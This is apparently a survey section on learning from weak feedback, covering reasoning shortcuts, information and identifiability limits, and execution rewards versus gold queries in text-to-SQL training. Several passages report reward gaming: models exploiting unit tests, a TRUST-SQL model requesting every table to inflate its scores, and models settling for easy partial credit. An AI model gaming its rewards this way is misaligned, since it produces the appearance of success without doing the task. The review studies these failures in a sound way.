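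Other researchers have tried to make the vote more reliable. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts an answer as correct only when it has a strong majority, and marks some answers as wrong. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) checks answers with outside tools, which add information that the model's own answers lack and can overturn a wrong majority answer.

He and colleagues expect rewards from text and from executed programs to scale further for the same reason. They argue that a compiler doesn't become a weaker verifier as the model improves. That is true of compilers but less true of unit tests, which a model can learn to exploit.

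## How much a weak signal can teach in principle

If two different readings of the input always lead to the same response from the environment, a model can't learn from those responses which reading is correct, even if every response is accurate and no matter how many examples it sees.

### Two digits and one answer

Suppose a model looks at two handwritten digits, each a 0 or a 1, and learns only whether they differ. A model that reads every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0 is still right about every pair. If it learns their sum instead, the mistake shows:

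| True digits | Swapped reading | Do they differ? | True sum | Sum after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 | No, in both readings | 0 | 2 |
| 0 and 1 | 1 and 0 | Yes, in both readings | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 | No, in both readings | 2 | 0 |

*On Learning Latent Models with Multi-Instance Weak Supervision* (Wang, Tsamoura and Roth, 2023) uses these two signals to show where learning from outcomes can fail. A model that is told whether digits differ can sort all the images into two groups, and a single labeled digit would tell it which group is which. Without that label, it can swap the groups and misidentify every digit while still getting every response right.

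### Reasoning shortcuts

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, studied this problem in neuro-symbolic systems, where a neural network recognizes concepts in an image and fixed rules turn the concepts into a decision. Suppose a car must stop for a red light or a pedestrian, and training checks only whether it stops. A network that mistakes pedestrians for red lights still produces the right decision every time. But if engineers reuse the network in an ambulance that may ignore red lights in an emergency, the ambulance will not stop for pedestrians during one.

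Marconato and colleagues call this a reasoning shortcut. A spurious program such as the one about the man in the yellow hat depends on the facts of a particular scene, whereas a shortcut fits the whole training set. To count the shortcuts, let g be a combination of true concepts, β the rule that turns concepts into a decision, and α a map from the true concepts to the ones the network reports. Training can't distinguish the correct map from any other α for which

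β(α(g)) = β(g), for every g in the training data

Take three binary digits and a rule that gives only their parity, meaning whether the number of 1s is odd. There are eight combinations, and the network can confuse each with any of the four that have the same parity, so 4⁸ = 65,536 maps fit perfectly and only one is correct. If a single network reads the digits one at a time, only the correct map fits, because swapping 0s and 1s in three digits changes the parity. (In two digits it doesn't, so this remedy fails in the earlier example.)

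The experimental results match the count. Marconato and colleagues trained three kinds of system on every combination of digits and kept 30 near-perfect models of each kind. All the parity models learned shortcuts, as did 83% to 100% of the models that added two handwritten digits. No models learned shortcuts when they read each digit separately.

Reading digits separately was not enough to learn them correctly when the training data covered only 16 of the 100 possible pairs. One system predicted the sums with an F1 of 99.3 but the digits with an F1 of 0.2. Adding a second kind of response, such as the product, can help. In another test with only a few pairs, the score on the digits was 0.0 after learning from sums alone, 37.6 from products alone, and 99.8 from both.

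More data of the same kind doesn't remove a shortcut. The tutorial *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) explains that shortcuts can persist even with unlimited, error-free data if the rules give the same decision for different concepts and the network is flexible enough to confuse them. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules, such as a swap that leaves every constraint satisfied.

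Shortcuts don't make the original decisions less accurate, so whether they matter depends on how people use the system. A user who only wants an answer from a database isn't affected if the query is wrong in a way that never changes the answer. But anyone who reads the query to check the answer, or reuses the parser with another database, could be misled.

### Counting bits

Even when the responses could settle everything, each one contains little information. A right-or-wrong response carries at most one bit, the information in a fair coin toss, and only if the learner succeeds half the time. If it succeeds with probability p, the average is

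H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

When an attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.01, its outcome carries about 0.08 bits of information on average. A success carries 6.6 bits but happens only about once in a hundred attempts. Each failure carries about 0.01 bits because it is expected.

Scene, the world of people in colored shirts and hats, allows more than 10¹⁵ well-formed programs. Identifying one of 10¹⁵ equally likely programs takes log₂(10¹⁵) bits, or about 50, which is more than 600 responses at 0.08 bits each. Testing many programs against one stored answer can't provide more information in total than the answer itself contains. If the answer is one of the 50 US states, that is at most 5.6 bits per question.

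A parser can still learn because it doesn't learn each program separately. For a vocabulary of 100 words with 13 candidate symbols each (the average in Clarke and colleagues' parser), choosing a symbol for every word takes 100 × log₂ 13, or about 370 bits, whether the training set has 250 questions or 250,000. The parser also has to learn how symbols nest, but those preferences carry over between questions. A good start makes each response more informative. Clarke and colleagues' parser got 22.2% of its questions right before training, which corresponds to 0.76 bits per response, over nine times as much as at 1% accuracy.

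The correct reading of a phrase fits every example, while most wrong readings fit only some. Suppose each wrong reading of "yellow hat" fits a given scene with a probability of 0.2, independently of the other scenes. The chance that it fits ten scenes is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. Even with 1,000 wrong readings, the chance that any of them fits all ten is only about 0.01%.

But this removes only coincidences, and the swap of 0s and 1s is not a coincidence. Counting bits gives the minimum number of examples needed for learning, but that minimum may not be enough.

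### When a signal separates the labels

*Learnability with Indirect Supervision Signals* (Wang, Ning and Roth, 2020) gives general conditions for learning from a signal that only correlates with the right label. The learner receives the signal but never the label, and it has some information about how likely each signal is given each label.

The theorem has three conditions. The model can't be infinitely flexible, the correct classifier must predict the signals at least as well as any other, and every wrong classifier must predict them noticeably worse. The last condition is identifiability, which they measure with

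η = the smallest value of (extra error in predicting the signal) / (error in predicting the label)

over all classifiers that make mistakes. If η is positive, then with high probability the classifier that best fits m examples has an error of at most about

(2b/η) · √(2d log m / m)

where b is the largest possible penalty for predicting one signal and d measures the model's flexibility. (This leaves out some smaller terms.) The error shrinks toward zero as m grows, but if η is half as large, the same guarantee takes roughly four times as many examples.

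To check whether η is positive, Wang, Ning and Roth compare the signals that different labels produce. Here is their example, with three labels and only two signals:

| Label | Chance of signal 1 | Chance of signal 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 90% |
| B | 50% | 50% |
| C | 90% | 10% |

One signal isn't enough to identify the label, but the average over many similar inputs is, because each label produces the signal at its own rate. This difference between labels is called separation. It is measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which reflects how easily data can tell two distributions apart. If labels A and B both produced signal 1 half the time, the divergence between them would be zero, and no number of signals could distinguish them.

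If neither of two signals separates a pair of labels, then a mixture where each example has one signal or the other usually doesn't either. An exception is when the learner knows how the signals are related. Suppose two annotators answer yes-or-no questions with unknown error rates. Either one could be wrong more than half the time, so the learner can't trust either alone. But if it knows that the first is more accurate by some margin, it can tell the two answers apart by comparing how often each annotator says yes. The first says yes more often than the second when the right answer is yes, and less often when it is no.

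The theorem assumes that some available classifier is perfect, and it requires separation for every possible input. Halving the error takes about four times as many examples under this guarantee, compared with about twice as many under the usual guarantee for correct labels. Indirect signals may not always be so much less efficient, because the theorem covers very weak signals as well as strong ones.

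### Labels hidden behind a known function

Executing a program is a special case in which the signal is a fixed function of the hidden decisions. Wang, Tsamoura and Roth analyze a simple version where a classifier assigns one of c labels to each of M inputs, and the learner sees only the result of a known function σ, such as the sum of M digits.

Their condition for learning is that if all M inputs have the same label, changing all of them to another label must change σ. The sum and the product of digits both satisfy it, but "do they differ?" doesn't. The condition is necessary because the training data might contain only one kind of input. It is also sufficient, if some available classifier is perfect and the model's flexibility is finite. To bring the error rate below ε, it is enough to have a number of examples proportional to

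c^(2M−2) / ε^M

apart from factors for the model's flexibility and the required confidence. For ten digits and an error rate of 1%, this comes to 10⁶ when M is 2 and 10¹⁴ when M is 4. The missing factors make these numbers useful only for comparison, but the growth is alarming.

The power of M comes from functions that hide single mistakes. If 1% of readings are wrong and a mistake is sure to show only when both inputs in a pair are wrong, only one pair in 10,000 is sure to reveal one. A single misread digit always changes a sum, so about 2% of pairs would reveal a mistake. For functions like the sum, the number of examples needed grows only in proportion to 1/ε, apart from logarithmic factors. A product can hide a single mistake, since 0 × 1 and 0 × 2 are both 0.

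Training a parser is more like training several classifiers at once, because a parser makes several kinds of decisions. The condition on σ must then be stricter, and every classifier must start out better than completely wrong. If one classifier reads a 1 as a 7 and another reads a 7 as a 1, the sum is still 8, so it doesn't reveal either mistake. A model that has to recognize both digits and operators also can't tell plus from times if every digit is 2, because 2 + 2 = 2 × 2. Liang and colleagues' parser had a similar problem with "sparse" when two different readings both gave the answer Alaska.

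Wang, Tsamoura and Roth made the task harder by multiplying the digits by unknown weights before adding them. With 4,000 pairs, the best methods learned to read 96% to 98% of digits. Ordinary training reached 93% with 4,000 labeled digits and 96% with 8,000. Since 4,000 pairs contain 8,000 digits, the two approaches are about equal when given the same number of digits, though the researchers present their result as better accuracy from fewer examples.

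With four digits per sum and 10,000 sums, the best method classified only 51% of digits correctly. Pretraining on 16 labeled digits raised that to 78%. When the weights were known, accuracy was above 98% even with ten digits per sum. Knowing exactly how the response depends on the hidden labels therefore helps a lot. Semantic parsers have this advantage because the database executes every program in a fixed way.

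### Totals instead of rewards for each step

Many tasks consist of a sequence of steps with a reward only at the end. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, asked how much a learner loses if it sees only the total reward, not the reward for each step. Their method fits a reward for every step so that the sums match the recorded totals, then uses the fitted rewards as if someone had supplied them.

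With n recorded sequences of H steps, the difference between a policy's estimated and true value is, with high probability, at most proportional to

H^(3/2) · √(C · log(|R|/δ) / n)

R is the set of reward functions the learner considers, and it must include the true one. δ is the allowed chance of failure. C measures coverage, the largest ratio between how often the policy takes an action in some state and how often that action appears in that state in the recorded data. If C stays the same, doubling the number of steps multiplies the data needed for the same guarantee by about eight, so the requirement grows quickly but not exponentially.

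The result is surprising because fitted rewards that are too high at one step and too low at another can still give the right total. But when many sequences pass through the same state, they combine different beginnings with different endings, and mistakes that cancel in one combination show up in others. Without shared states, coverage would have to hold for entire sequences. If a new policy always chooses the better of two actions and the old one chose at random, the ratio of their probabilities is 2 for one action but 2²⁰, or about a million, for a sequence of 20.

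Totals are almost as informative as rewards for each step only if the problem has the right structure. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar result to the earlier theorem for a learner that collects its own data, but it also constructs a family of two-step problems where learning from totals is exponentially harder. In these problems, with d unknown quantities in the reward, the number of attempts needed grows roughly with d² when the learner sees a reward for each step, and at least exponentially in d when it sees only the total.

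### Scoring a signal before training

A developer may have to choose between several weak signals, for instance one dataset with missing labels and another with wrong ones. He, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Foreseeing the Benefits of Incidental Supervision*, propose a score called PABI for comparing them without training a model on every combination. It starts from a prior, which gives a probability to each possible labeling rule, and measures how much closer the signal brings the prior to the true rule:

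PABI = √(1 − KL(π* ‖ π̃₀) / KL(π* ‖ π₀))

π₀ is the prior without the signal, π̃₀ is the prior with it, π* puts all its probability on the true rule, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. A useless signal scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. Since nobody knows the true rule in advance, He and colleagues use an approximation based on entropy, the remaining uncertainty:

PABI ≈ √(1 − H(π̃₀) / ln |C|)

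where |C| is the number of possible rules, all equally likely at the start. If 20% of labels are missing, the score is √0.8, or 0.89. If 20% are wrong, in random ways, and there are 37 possible labels, it is 0.81. By this measure, it is better to leave a label blank than to guess and be wrong.

He and colleagues tested PABI on the task of finding names in text and sorting them into 18 types. They gave a small network about 31,000 correctly labeled words and another 274,000 with labels that were incomplete, wrong, from a related task or a mixture of these. The correlation between PABI and the improvement in the network's results was 0.92, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship.

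They also used data from other sources to improve name tagging on Twitter and question answering on the SQuAD dataset. The correlations were 0.96 for name tagging and 0.99 to 1.00 for question answering, but they are based on only three and five other datasets, respectively. With only three, even a poor measure can look perfect. Vocabulary overlap ranked the three name-tagging datasets in exactly the wrong order, a rank correlation of -1. For data from other sources, computing the score also requires training a model on each source and testing it on some correct labels, so it reduces trial and error but doesn't eliminate training.

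*PInKS* (2022) later used the score to measure how informative automatically labeled data was for commonsense reasoning, and found that it was much less informative when the labeling patterns were less precise.

PABI measures how much uncertainty a signal removes, but not whether the remaining uncertainty matters. For example, 1,000 images of binary digits have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible labelings. Enough comparisons of whether two digits differ would leave only the correct labeling and its opposite, so the score would be √(1 − 1/1,000), or 0.9995. But a model trained on that signal alone could be wrong about every image. This is less of a problem in He and colleagues' setting, because the learner also has a few correct labels, and one is enough to identify the correct labeling.

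### Where the assumptions fail for large models

The theorems by Roth's group assume that the learner finds the classifier that best fits a fixed set of examples. Wang, Tsamoura and Roth note that finding it exactly is intractable even for simple linear classifiers, so in practice learners minimize an approximate measure of error. A language model in reinforcement learning produces its own examples instead of using a fixed set, so it gets no direct evidence about solutions it never tries. The guarantees also weaken as the model becomes more flexible. With billions of weights, the bound on the error would be far above 100% for any realistic number of examples, even if the model learns quickly.

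The more specific problem with the theorem about totals is that it relies on sequences that share states. Jia and colleagues present it as a reason to reconsider whether language models need labels for each step, but when a language model writes one token at a time, the state is all the text so far. Two texts that differ in an early word never reach the same state again. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that coverage must then hold for whole texts. If training makes each token in a 1,000-token answer 1% more likely, the whole answer becomes about 21,000 times as likely (1.01¹⁰⁰⁰).

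Correct written reasoning is also not identifiable from checks of the final answer alone, no matter how much data is available.

PABI's approximation assumes that all rules are equally likely at the start, which is far from true after pretraining. He and colleagues also warn that the score may not work well when the model already performs well on the task or has many correct labels.

Pretraining can also make learning easier than the theorems suggest, because they ignore what a model has already learned. A model that reads 90% of digits correctly starts much closer to the correct reading than to the swapped one, so learning only whether two digits differ could be enough to improve it. But suppose a company's database uses the codes A and B for two types of account, and every training question has the same answer whichever code the model assigns to each type. The model then can't learn the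 correct assignment from either pretraining or the answers.

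## Weak feedback compared with full supervision

In theory, a learner needs more examples when it sees only a program's result than when it sees the program itself. Measuring the difference in practice requires training the same model on the same questions and changing only the training signal, which few studies do. On Geoquery, for instance, the same parser scored 7.2 points higher when trained on gold programs than on right-or-wrong feedback, but the feedback version also discarded its failed attempts, so more than the training signal changed.

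### One parser and two training signals

Yih, Richardson and colleagues (2016) made the cleanest comparison in *The Value of Semantic Parse Labeling for Knowledge Base Question Answering*. They trained STAGG, a parser for questions about Freebase, once on 3,098 questions with answers and once on the same questions with gold programs.

STAGG builds a program in stages. It chooses an entity in the question, then a chain of relations leading from that entity to the answer, and then any further conditions. To learn from answers, it searches for programs that connect the question's entities to the known answers. It scores each program by the F1 between its results and those answers, and learns to rank the best programs first. To train on gold programs, Yih and colleagues changed only the score:

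score(z) = F1 of z's results if z matches all or part of the gold program, and 0 otherwise.

The gold program therefore acts as a filter against spurious programs, and the rest of the learner stays the same. On 1,639 test questions, the two versions scored as follows:

| Training signal | Precision | Recall | F1 | Whole answer list correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 67.3 | 73.1 | 66.8 | 58.8% |
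| Gold programs | 70.9 | 80.3 | 71.7 | 63.9% |

The difference in the last column is about 84 questions, too many to attribute to chance. Training on answers did worse even though the test scored only the answers.

One training question was "what are the songs that justin bieber write?" Searching for programs by their answers produced one that returns the tracks he recorded, but the question is about the songs he composed. The two lists overlap for a singer who writes songs, so a program that uses the wrong relation can still score highly.

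Yih and colleagues suspect that the gap comes from the size of Freebase, where many paths connect an entity to the same answer. Suppose each wrong path has a 1% chance of reaching the right answer. A question with 10 wrong paths then has 0.1 spurious programs on average, and one with 1,000 has 10. Yih and colleagues expect gold programs to help less in domains with few paths. Geoquery fits that expectation fairly well, since later parsers trained on its answers roughly matched those trained on gold programs. But the study did not vary the size of the database, so the explanation remains a conjecture.

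### When the program costs less than the answer

The usual argument for learning from responses is that answers are cheaper than programs. Yih and colleagues had one expert label 50 questions both ways and found the opposite:

| | Answers from crowd workers | Answers from the expert | Programs from the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per question | Unknown | 82 seconds | 21 seconds |
| Correct labels | 66% | 92% | 94% |

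Yih and colleagues built an interface that let the expert create queries by making a series of choices instead of typing them. For "who voiced meg on family guy?", the expert picks Meg Griffin from a list of entities, picks "actor" as the relation, and adds filters for the series and for voice roles. Software then writes the query. Only about 3% of the questions in the dataset needed a query edited by hand.

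Finding the answers took longer because even a simple question can have many. A program describes them all at once, while an annotator without a program has to find each one. Crowd workers gave a complete list for only 6 of the 14 sampled questions that had several answers.

At the expert's speed, labeling the 3,098 training questions would take about 18 hours with programs and 71 hours with answers. Running the programs also produces the answers. If programs take less time to collect and are more informative, there is little reason to train on answers alone.

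This is a small test, though. The expert labeled the same questions twice, so familiarity may have sped up whichever method came second, and the times leave out the work of building the interface. Most of the questions were also simple. For harder databases, where a gold program can take half an hour to write, providing just the answer may still be much faster. And where answers already exist, as they do for math competitions, using them takes less work than labeling programs with any interface.

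### Gold queries and execution rewards

Most recent studies of language models that write SQL find that feedback does better than gold programs. They compare fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on complete written examples, with an execution reward, which depends on whether the model's query returns the right result. Lei, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Table*, tried both on a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters:

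| Training | BIRD | Spider |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.7% | 77.8% |
| Fine-tuning on gold queries | 55.4% | 79.1% |
| Fine-tuning on reasoning and queries from stronger models | 59.6% | 82.9% |
| Execution reward | 62.4% | 83.2% |
| Fine-tuning on reasoning, then execution reward | 63.2% | 84.2% |

On BIRD, training with the execution reward beat training on gold queries by 7 points. This is surprising because running a gold query gives its result, so the query contains at least as much information as the result.

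The likely explanation is that a gold query no longer specifies everything the model should write. The 2010 parser wrote only a query, so the gold query was its entire target output. A language model can reason before it writes the query, and the gold query doesn't include that reasoning. Fine-tuning on bare queries teaches the model to skip the reasoning, while a model trained with the reward can reason in whatever way works. Adding reasoning to the fine-tuning examples recovered 4.2 of the 7 points, even though Lei and colleagues had discarded about 90% of the generated reasoning as repetitive. On two fact-checking datasets, which probably require less reasoning, training with the reward scored 3.3 points higher than plain fine-tuning on one and 0.3 points lower on the other.

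The reward doesn't save any annotation in these experiments. *Reward Blindness* (2026) defines it as a comparison between the result of the model's query and the result of the gold query. Annotators had to write the gold query either way, so the studies compare two uses of the same labels.

Kulkarni and Srikumar (2025), in *Reinforcing Code Generation*, come closer to the original proposal. They trained models on 2,961 questions with answers, without using the gold queries. The accuracy of SQLCoder-7B rose from 31.5% to 49.8%, close to the 52.1% of a version ten times as large. A second model, CodeGemma, made fewer syntax errors but gave no more correct answers. The answers came from queries generated from templates, so Kulkarni and Srikumar could have fine-tuned a model on those queries for comparison, but they don't report doing so.

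### Unequal data and computing power

Some of the reward's advantage comes from training with more data and computation. *Think2SQL* (Papicchio, Cagliero and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model scored 55.2% on BIRD when trained with an execution reward, compared with 49.4% when fine-tuned on queries with reasoning. But the fine-tuning used 913 examples and took 20 minutes on four processors. The reward training used 9,007 examples and took 60 hours on eight faster processors, which is 360 times as many processor-hours.

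Fine-tuning can also be done on a much larger scale. Yao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Arctic-Text2SQL-R1*, give figures for two related models. OmniSQL-7B is a Qwen2.5-Coder model whose developers fine-tuned it mainly on about 2.5 million synthetic examples. These are the scores on BIRD:

| Starting model | Before reward training | After reward training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 50.9% | 63.9% |
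| OmniSQL-7B | 63.9% | 67.6% |

Training the plain model with a reward on about 8,000 BIRD questions gave it the same score as fine-tuning on 2.5 million examples. The exact tie is a coincidence, and the models used different prompts, which affect scores a lot on this task. But combining the two methods worked best, so fine-tuning must have taught the model something the reward alone did not.

Fine-tuning before reward training doesn't always help. Papicchio and colleagues' model fell from 55.2% to 51.6% when they fine-tuned it first. Yao and colleagues cite a similar loss for *SQL-R1* (2025), from 63.1% to 59.2%, after fine-tuning on 200,000 examples. Neither comparison shows why, but fine-tuning may have taught these models a style of reasoning that suited them less well than the one they would have developed through reward training alone.

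A strong starting model leaves less room for either method to improve it. *ReToolSQL* (2026) starts from a 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model that already scores 71.2% on BIRD. Fine-tuning raised this to 72.7%, an execution reward to 73.7%, and both together to about 74.3%. The reward's lead over fine-tuning is only 15 questions out of 1,534. With 16 attempts per question, fine-tuning raised the share of questions solved at least once from 76.9% to 81.3%, while the reward raised it only to 77.2%. This fits the sharpening argument, since the fine-tuning examples included solutions from a teacher that had extra information.

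In *Optimizing Small Language Models for NL2SQL via Chain-of-Thought Fine-Tuning* (2026), fine-tuning two Gemini models on question-query pairs alone changed their accuracy by less than one percentage point. The paper attributes a drop from 62.5% to 57.5% on complex questions to overfitting, but that is a difference of only two questions out of 40.

### What the gold query can add

Gold programs have a clear advantage on questions where every attempt fails, because the reward then has no success to reinforce. In *COAL-SQL*, Cai, Pan and colleagues (2026) found that every attempt failed on 15.1% of their training questions at the start. For these questions, they gave the gold query to a stronger model and had it write reasoning that leads to a query. They kept the reasoning if that query returned the right result, and fine-tuned on it during reward training. The combined method scored 64.9%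 on BIRD with about 12,600 distinct examples.

Fine-tuning can also steer a model away from a shortcut. In *TRUST-SQL* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model must find the relevant tables before writing a query. It scored 46.2% on BIRD after fine-tuning, 59.9% with rewards alone and 64.9% with both. The model trained on rewards alone had learned to request every table and column in its first turn. *TRUST-SQL* calls that model's scores "largely illusory", because requesting everything avoids the search that training was meant to teach. This strategy would also fail on a database too large to read at once.

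Developers can put more of the gold query's information into the reward. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026) describes Reasoning-SQL as giving partial credit for naming the right tables and for using wording similar to the gold query. Papicchio and colleagues instead gave partial credit for nearly correct results, which raised accuracy by 0.9 points for their 7-billion-parameter model and 1.5 points for a smaller one. Yao and colleagues found that finer-grained rewards made models "lazy", settling for easy partial credit. Their model trained with a simple reward scored 66.5%, against a published 64.2% for Reasoning-SQL with the same starting model, though the two systems also filtered their data differently.

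### Errors in the gold queries

Errors in BIRD's labels make small gaps between scores hard to interpret. *MCI-SQL* (2026) reports corrections to 412 of BIRD's development questions, or about 27%. Jin and Zhu found errors in more than half of a smaller sample. A model that copies the annotators' habits can gain points by making the same mistakes. Published scores also mix development and test questions, as *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* warns, so a chart of methods and scores is not a controlled comparison.

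The errors also harm training. Zhu and Choi found that training the language model Kimi-K2.6 on about 2,500 corrected BIRD examples raised its accuracy on a verified test set by 7.2 points. Training on the original examples lowered it by 7.0 points, although there were almost four times as many. In a separate test, a model trained on uncorrected data handled duplicates properly in only 5 of the 30 problems where duplicates mattered, because the annotators had often forgotten to remove them.

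In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) trained five models on the same 600 BIRD questions, with the original labels and with corrected ones. The original labels gave 5% to 12% lower accuracy. They also rechecked the math data that Shao and colleagues had used to reward wrong answers, and found that at least 16% of the "wrong" answers were right. After they removed these, training on wrong answers scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than training on correct answers, and no better than rewarding the format alone.

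These experiments don't show whether bad labels harm fine-tuning or reward training more. When a wrong gold query returns the right result, it misleads fine-tuning, but the reward still has a correct answer to compare with. When the result is also wrong, fine-tuning teaches the mistake and the reward penalizes correct queries. Empty results, which were the weakness of the original Jobs database, are a problem mainly for the reward. Yao and colleagues removed about 1,400 BIRD questions, mostly because their gold queries returned empty results.

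Correcting the gold queries doesn't make the reward accurate either. Zhu and Choi used a program that looks for a small database on which two queries give different results. It found such a database for 32.8% of the queries that had earned a reward, and the rate did not fall during training. In one case, the question called for the average order total, but the model averaged the prices of individual items. The result was the same because each of the customer's orders contained one item. Some of these differences may require data that the real database would never contain, so 32.8% could overstate the practical problem.

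### Judging answers and judging steps

In mathematics, a worked solution is the equivalent of a gold program, and people can also judge each step of a model's own solution. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) compared feedback on the final answer with feedback on the steps. Feedback on the answer was an efficient way to get correct answers, but sound reasoning required feedback on the steps or something that approximated it. The paper recommends judging outcomes where a reliable and complete check exists, and judging steps elsewhere.

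The finding about right answers has held up well. R1-Zero became good at competition math without any labels for its steps. The finding about reasoning still matters, since small models often reach right answers through flawed steps. Developers increasingly use rules or another model to judge the steps, instead of paying people to label them.

Zhu and Choi use simple rules that can be applied without a human judge. BIRD questions come with notes on how to interpret them, such as one that defines "sodium-free" as zero sodium, and their model sometimes ignored these notes. In one case it counted any recipe with less than 5 units of sodium. They therefore required the model to turn each note into a query condition and check the finished query against it, with a penalty of 0.1 for skipping a step. Ignored notes caused 8 of 33 failures before this change and 1 of 23 afterward. The samples are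 small, and a model could in principle fill in the required steps without doing the reasoning they call for.

*TRUST-SQL* rewards two steps of each attempt separately. The model first searches for and commits to a set of tables and columns, then writes the query. The search reward compares that set with the tables and columns in the gold query, while the query reward depends on the query's result. An ordinary group-relative update would penalize a successful search whenever the query that followed it was wrong. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* reports that separating the rewards gave a 9.9% relative improvement with the same model and data. This method needs the gold query because an answer alone doesn't show which tables the model should have chosen.

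### New tasks and old abilities

The comparison also has to cover how well a model handles new questions. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025) makes the strongest claim for rewards. In tests that included a visual navigation task, what models learned from reward training carried over to changed rules and unfamiliar images, while fine-tuning mostly taught the rules seen in training. However, the reward training started from a fine-tuned model and, according to the paper, needed this start to produce output in a stable format.

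"Memorizes" is too strong a word for what happens in text-to-SQL. Papicchio and colleagues trained their 7-billion-parameter model only on BIRD and then tested it on other datasets. The reward here includes partial credit:

| Test set | Before training | Fine-tuning | Reward | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 77.6% | 79.9% | 82.2% | 82.6% |
| Spider with synonyms | 70.3% | 77.4% | 76.9% | 79.4% |
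| Spider with domain knowledge | 65.2% | 65.2% | 73.1% | 68.7% |
| KaggleDBQA, real-world databases | 24.7% | 38.0% | 43.6% | 44.1% |

Fine-tuning improved accuracy on three of the four sets, with about a tenth of the examples that reward training used. Reward training did better than fine-tuning on three sets, and combining the two was best on three. Reward training had its clearest advantage on questions that require subject knowledge, where fine-tuning gave no improvement.

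Work on models that process images also suggests that the quality of the examples matters. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) proposes filtering the fine-tuning data to close the gap with reinforcement learning, and notes that training on a stronger model's outputs can sometimes match or beat it. In *Advancing Multimodal Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning with Cold Start* (2025), a model trained with rewards alone scored 48.79, slightly below one fine-tuned on good reasoning examples, and a model trained with both scored 50.84.

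Training on a new task can also damage abilities that a model already has. Pari, Shenfeld and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, argue that online reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own current outputs, causes less of this forgetting. A simple example suggests why it might. Suppose a model answers a question with correct query A 30% of the time, with equally correct query B 1% of the time, and otherwise with a wrong query. If the annotator happened to write B, fine-tuning pushes the model toward B, while a reward mostly strengthens A. The distance the model has to move to make one query certain, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence from its old probabilities, is

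ln(1/0.30) ≈ 1.2 for A, and ln(1/0.01) ≈ 4.6 for B.

A larger change has more chance of disturbing other behavior, although the distance on one question doesn't show what happens on unrelated tasks.

*CogniSQL-R1-Zero* (2025) reports a result that fits this account. Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 5,024 verified solutions from a larger model lowered its accuracy on BIRD from about 52% to 46%. Fine-tuning on correct queries that the Qwen model had written itself helped it recover. But the model lost accuracy on the task it was being trained for, so this isn't forgetting in the usual sense. Lei and colleagues' model also improved by almost 9 points after learning from stronger models' solutions, which doesn't fit the account.

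### The gaps side by side

A positive number in this table means full supervision did better than outcome feedback, and a negative number means it did worse. For language models, full supervision here includes fine-tuning on reasoning that another model wrote.

| Study | Task | Gap in points | What else differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarke and colleagues | Geoquery | +7.2 | The feedback learner ignored failures |
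| MAPO | WikiSQL | +5.9 | The whole parser |
| Yih and colleagues | Freebase | +4.9 | Almost nothing |
| Neural Symbolic Machines | Freebase | +2.7 | The whole parser |
| *ReToolSQL* | BIRD | −1.0 | The fine-tuning examples included a teacher's solutions |
| Lei and colleagues, with reasoning | BIRD | −2.8 | Fine-tuning used a filtered set of examples |
| Papicchio and colleagues | BIRD | −5.8 | Fine-tuning used a tenth of the examples |
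| Lei and colleagues, without reasoning | BIRD | −7.0 | The gold queries contained no reasoning |
| *TRUST-SQL* | BIRD | −13.7 | The reward-trained model found a shortcut |
| *DeepSeek-R1* | AIME 2024 | −18.9 | A few thousand examples against 10,400 steps of reward training |

When language models replace the older parsers, weak feedback outperforms full supervision instead of trailing it. Although a program's result is still no more informative than the program itself, pretrained models succeed often enough to learn from rewards, and they write reasoning that a gold program doesn't contain. Several of the reward-trained models also had far more examples or computing power.

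Gold programs should help most when many wrong programs return the right answer, when nearly every attempt fails, or when the expected result is empty. Their advantage shrinks when the learner makes good use of its failures or when few wrong programs can pass the check. Outcome feedback tends to work better when the task needs reasoning that the written targets leave out and the model can already solve some questions. When the model is already strong, as in *ReToolSQL*, the choice between gold programs and outcome feedback makes little difference to its accuracy on a single attempt.
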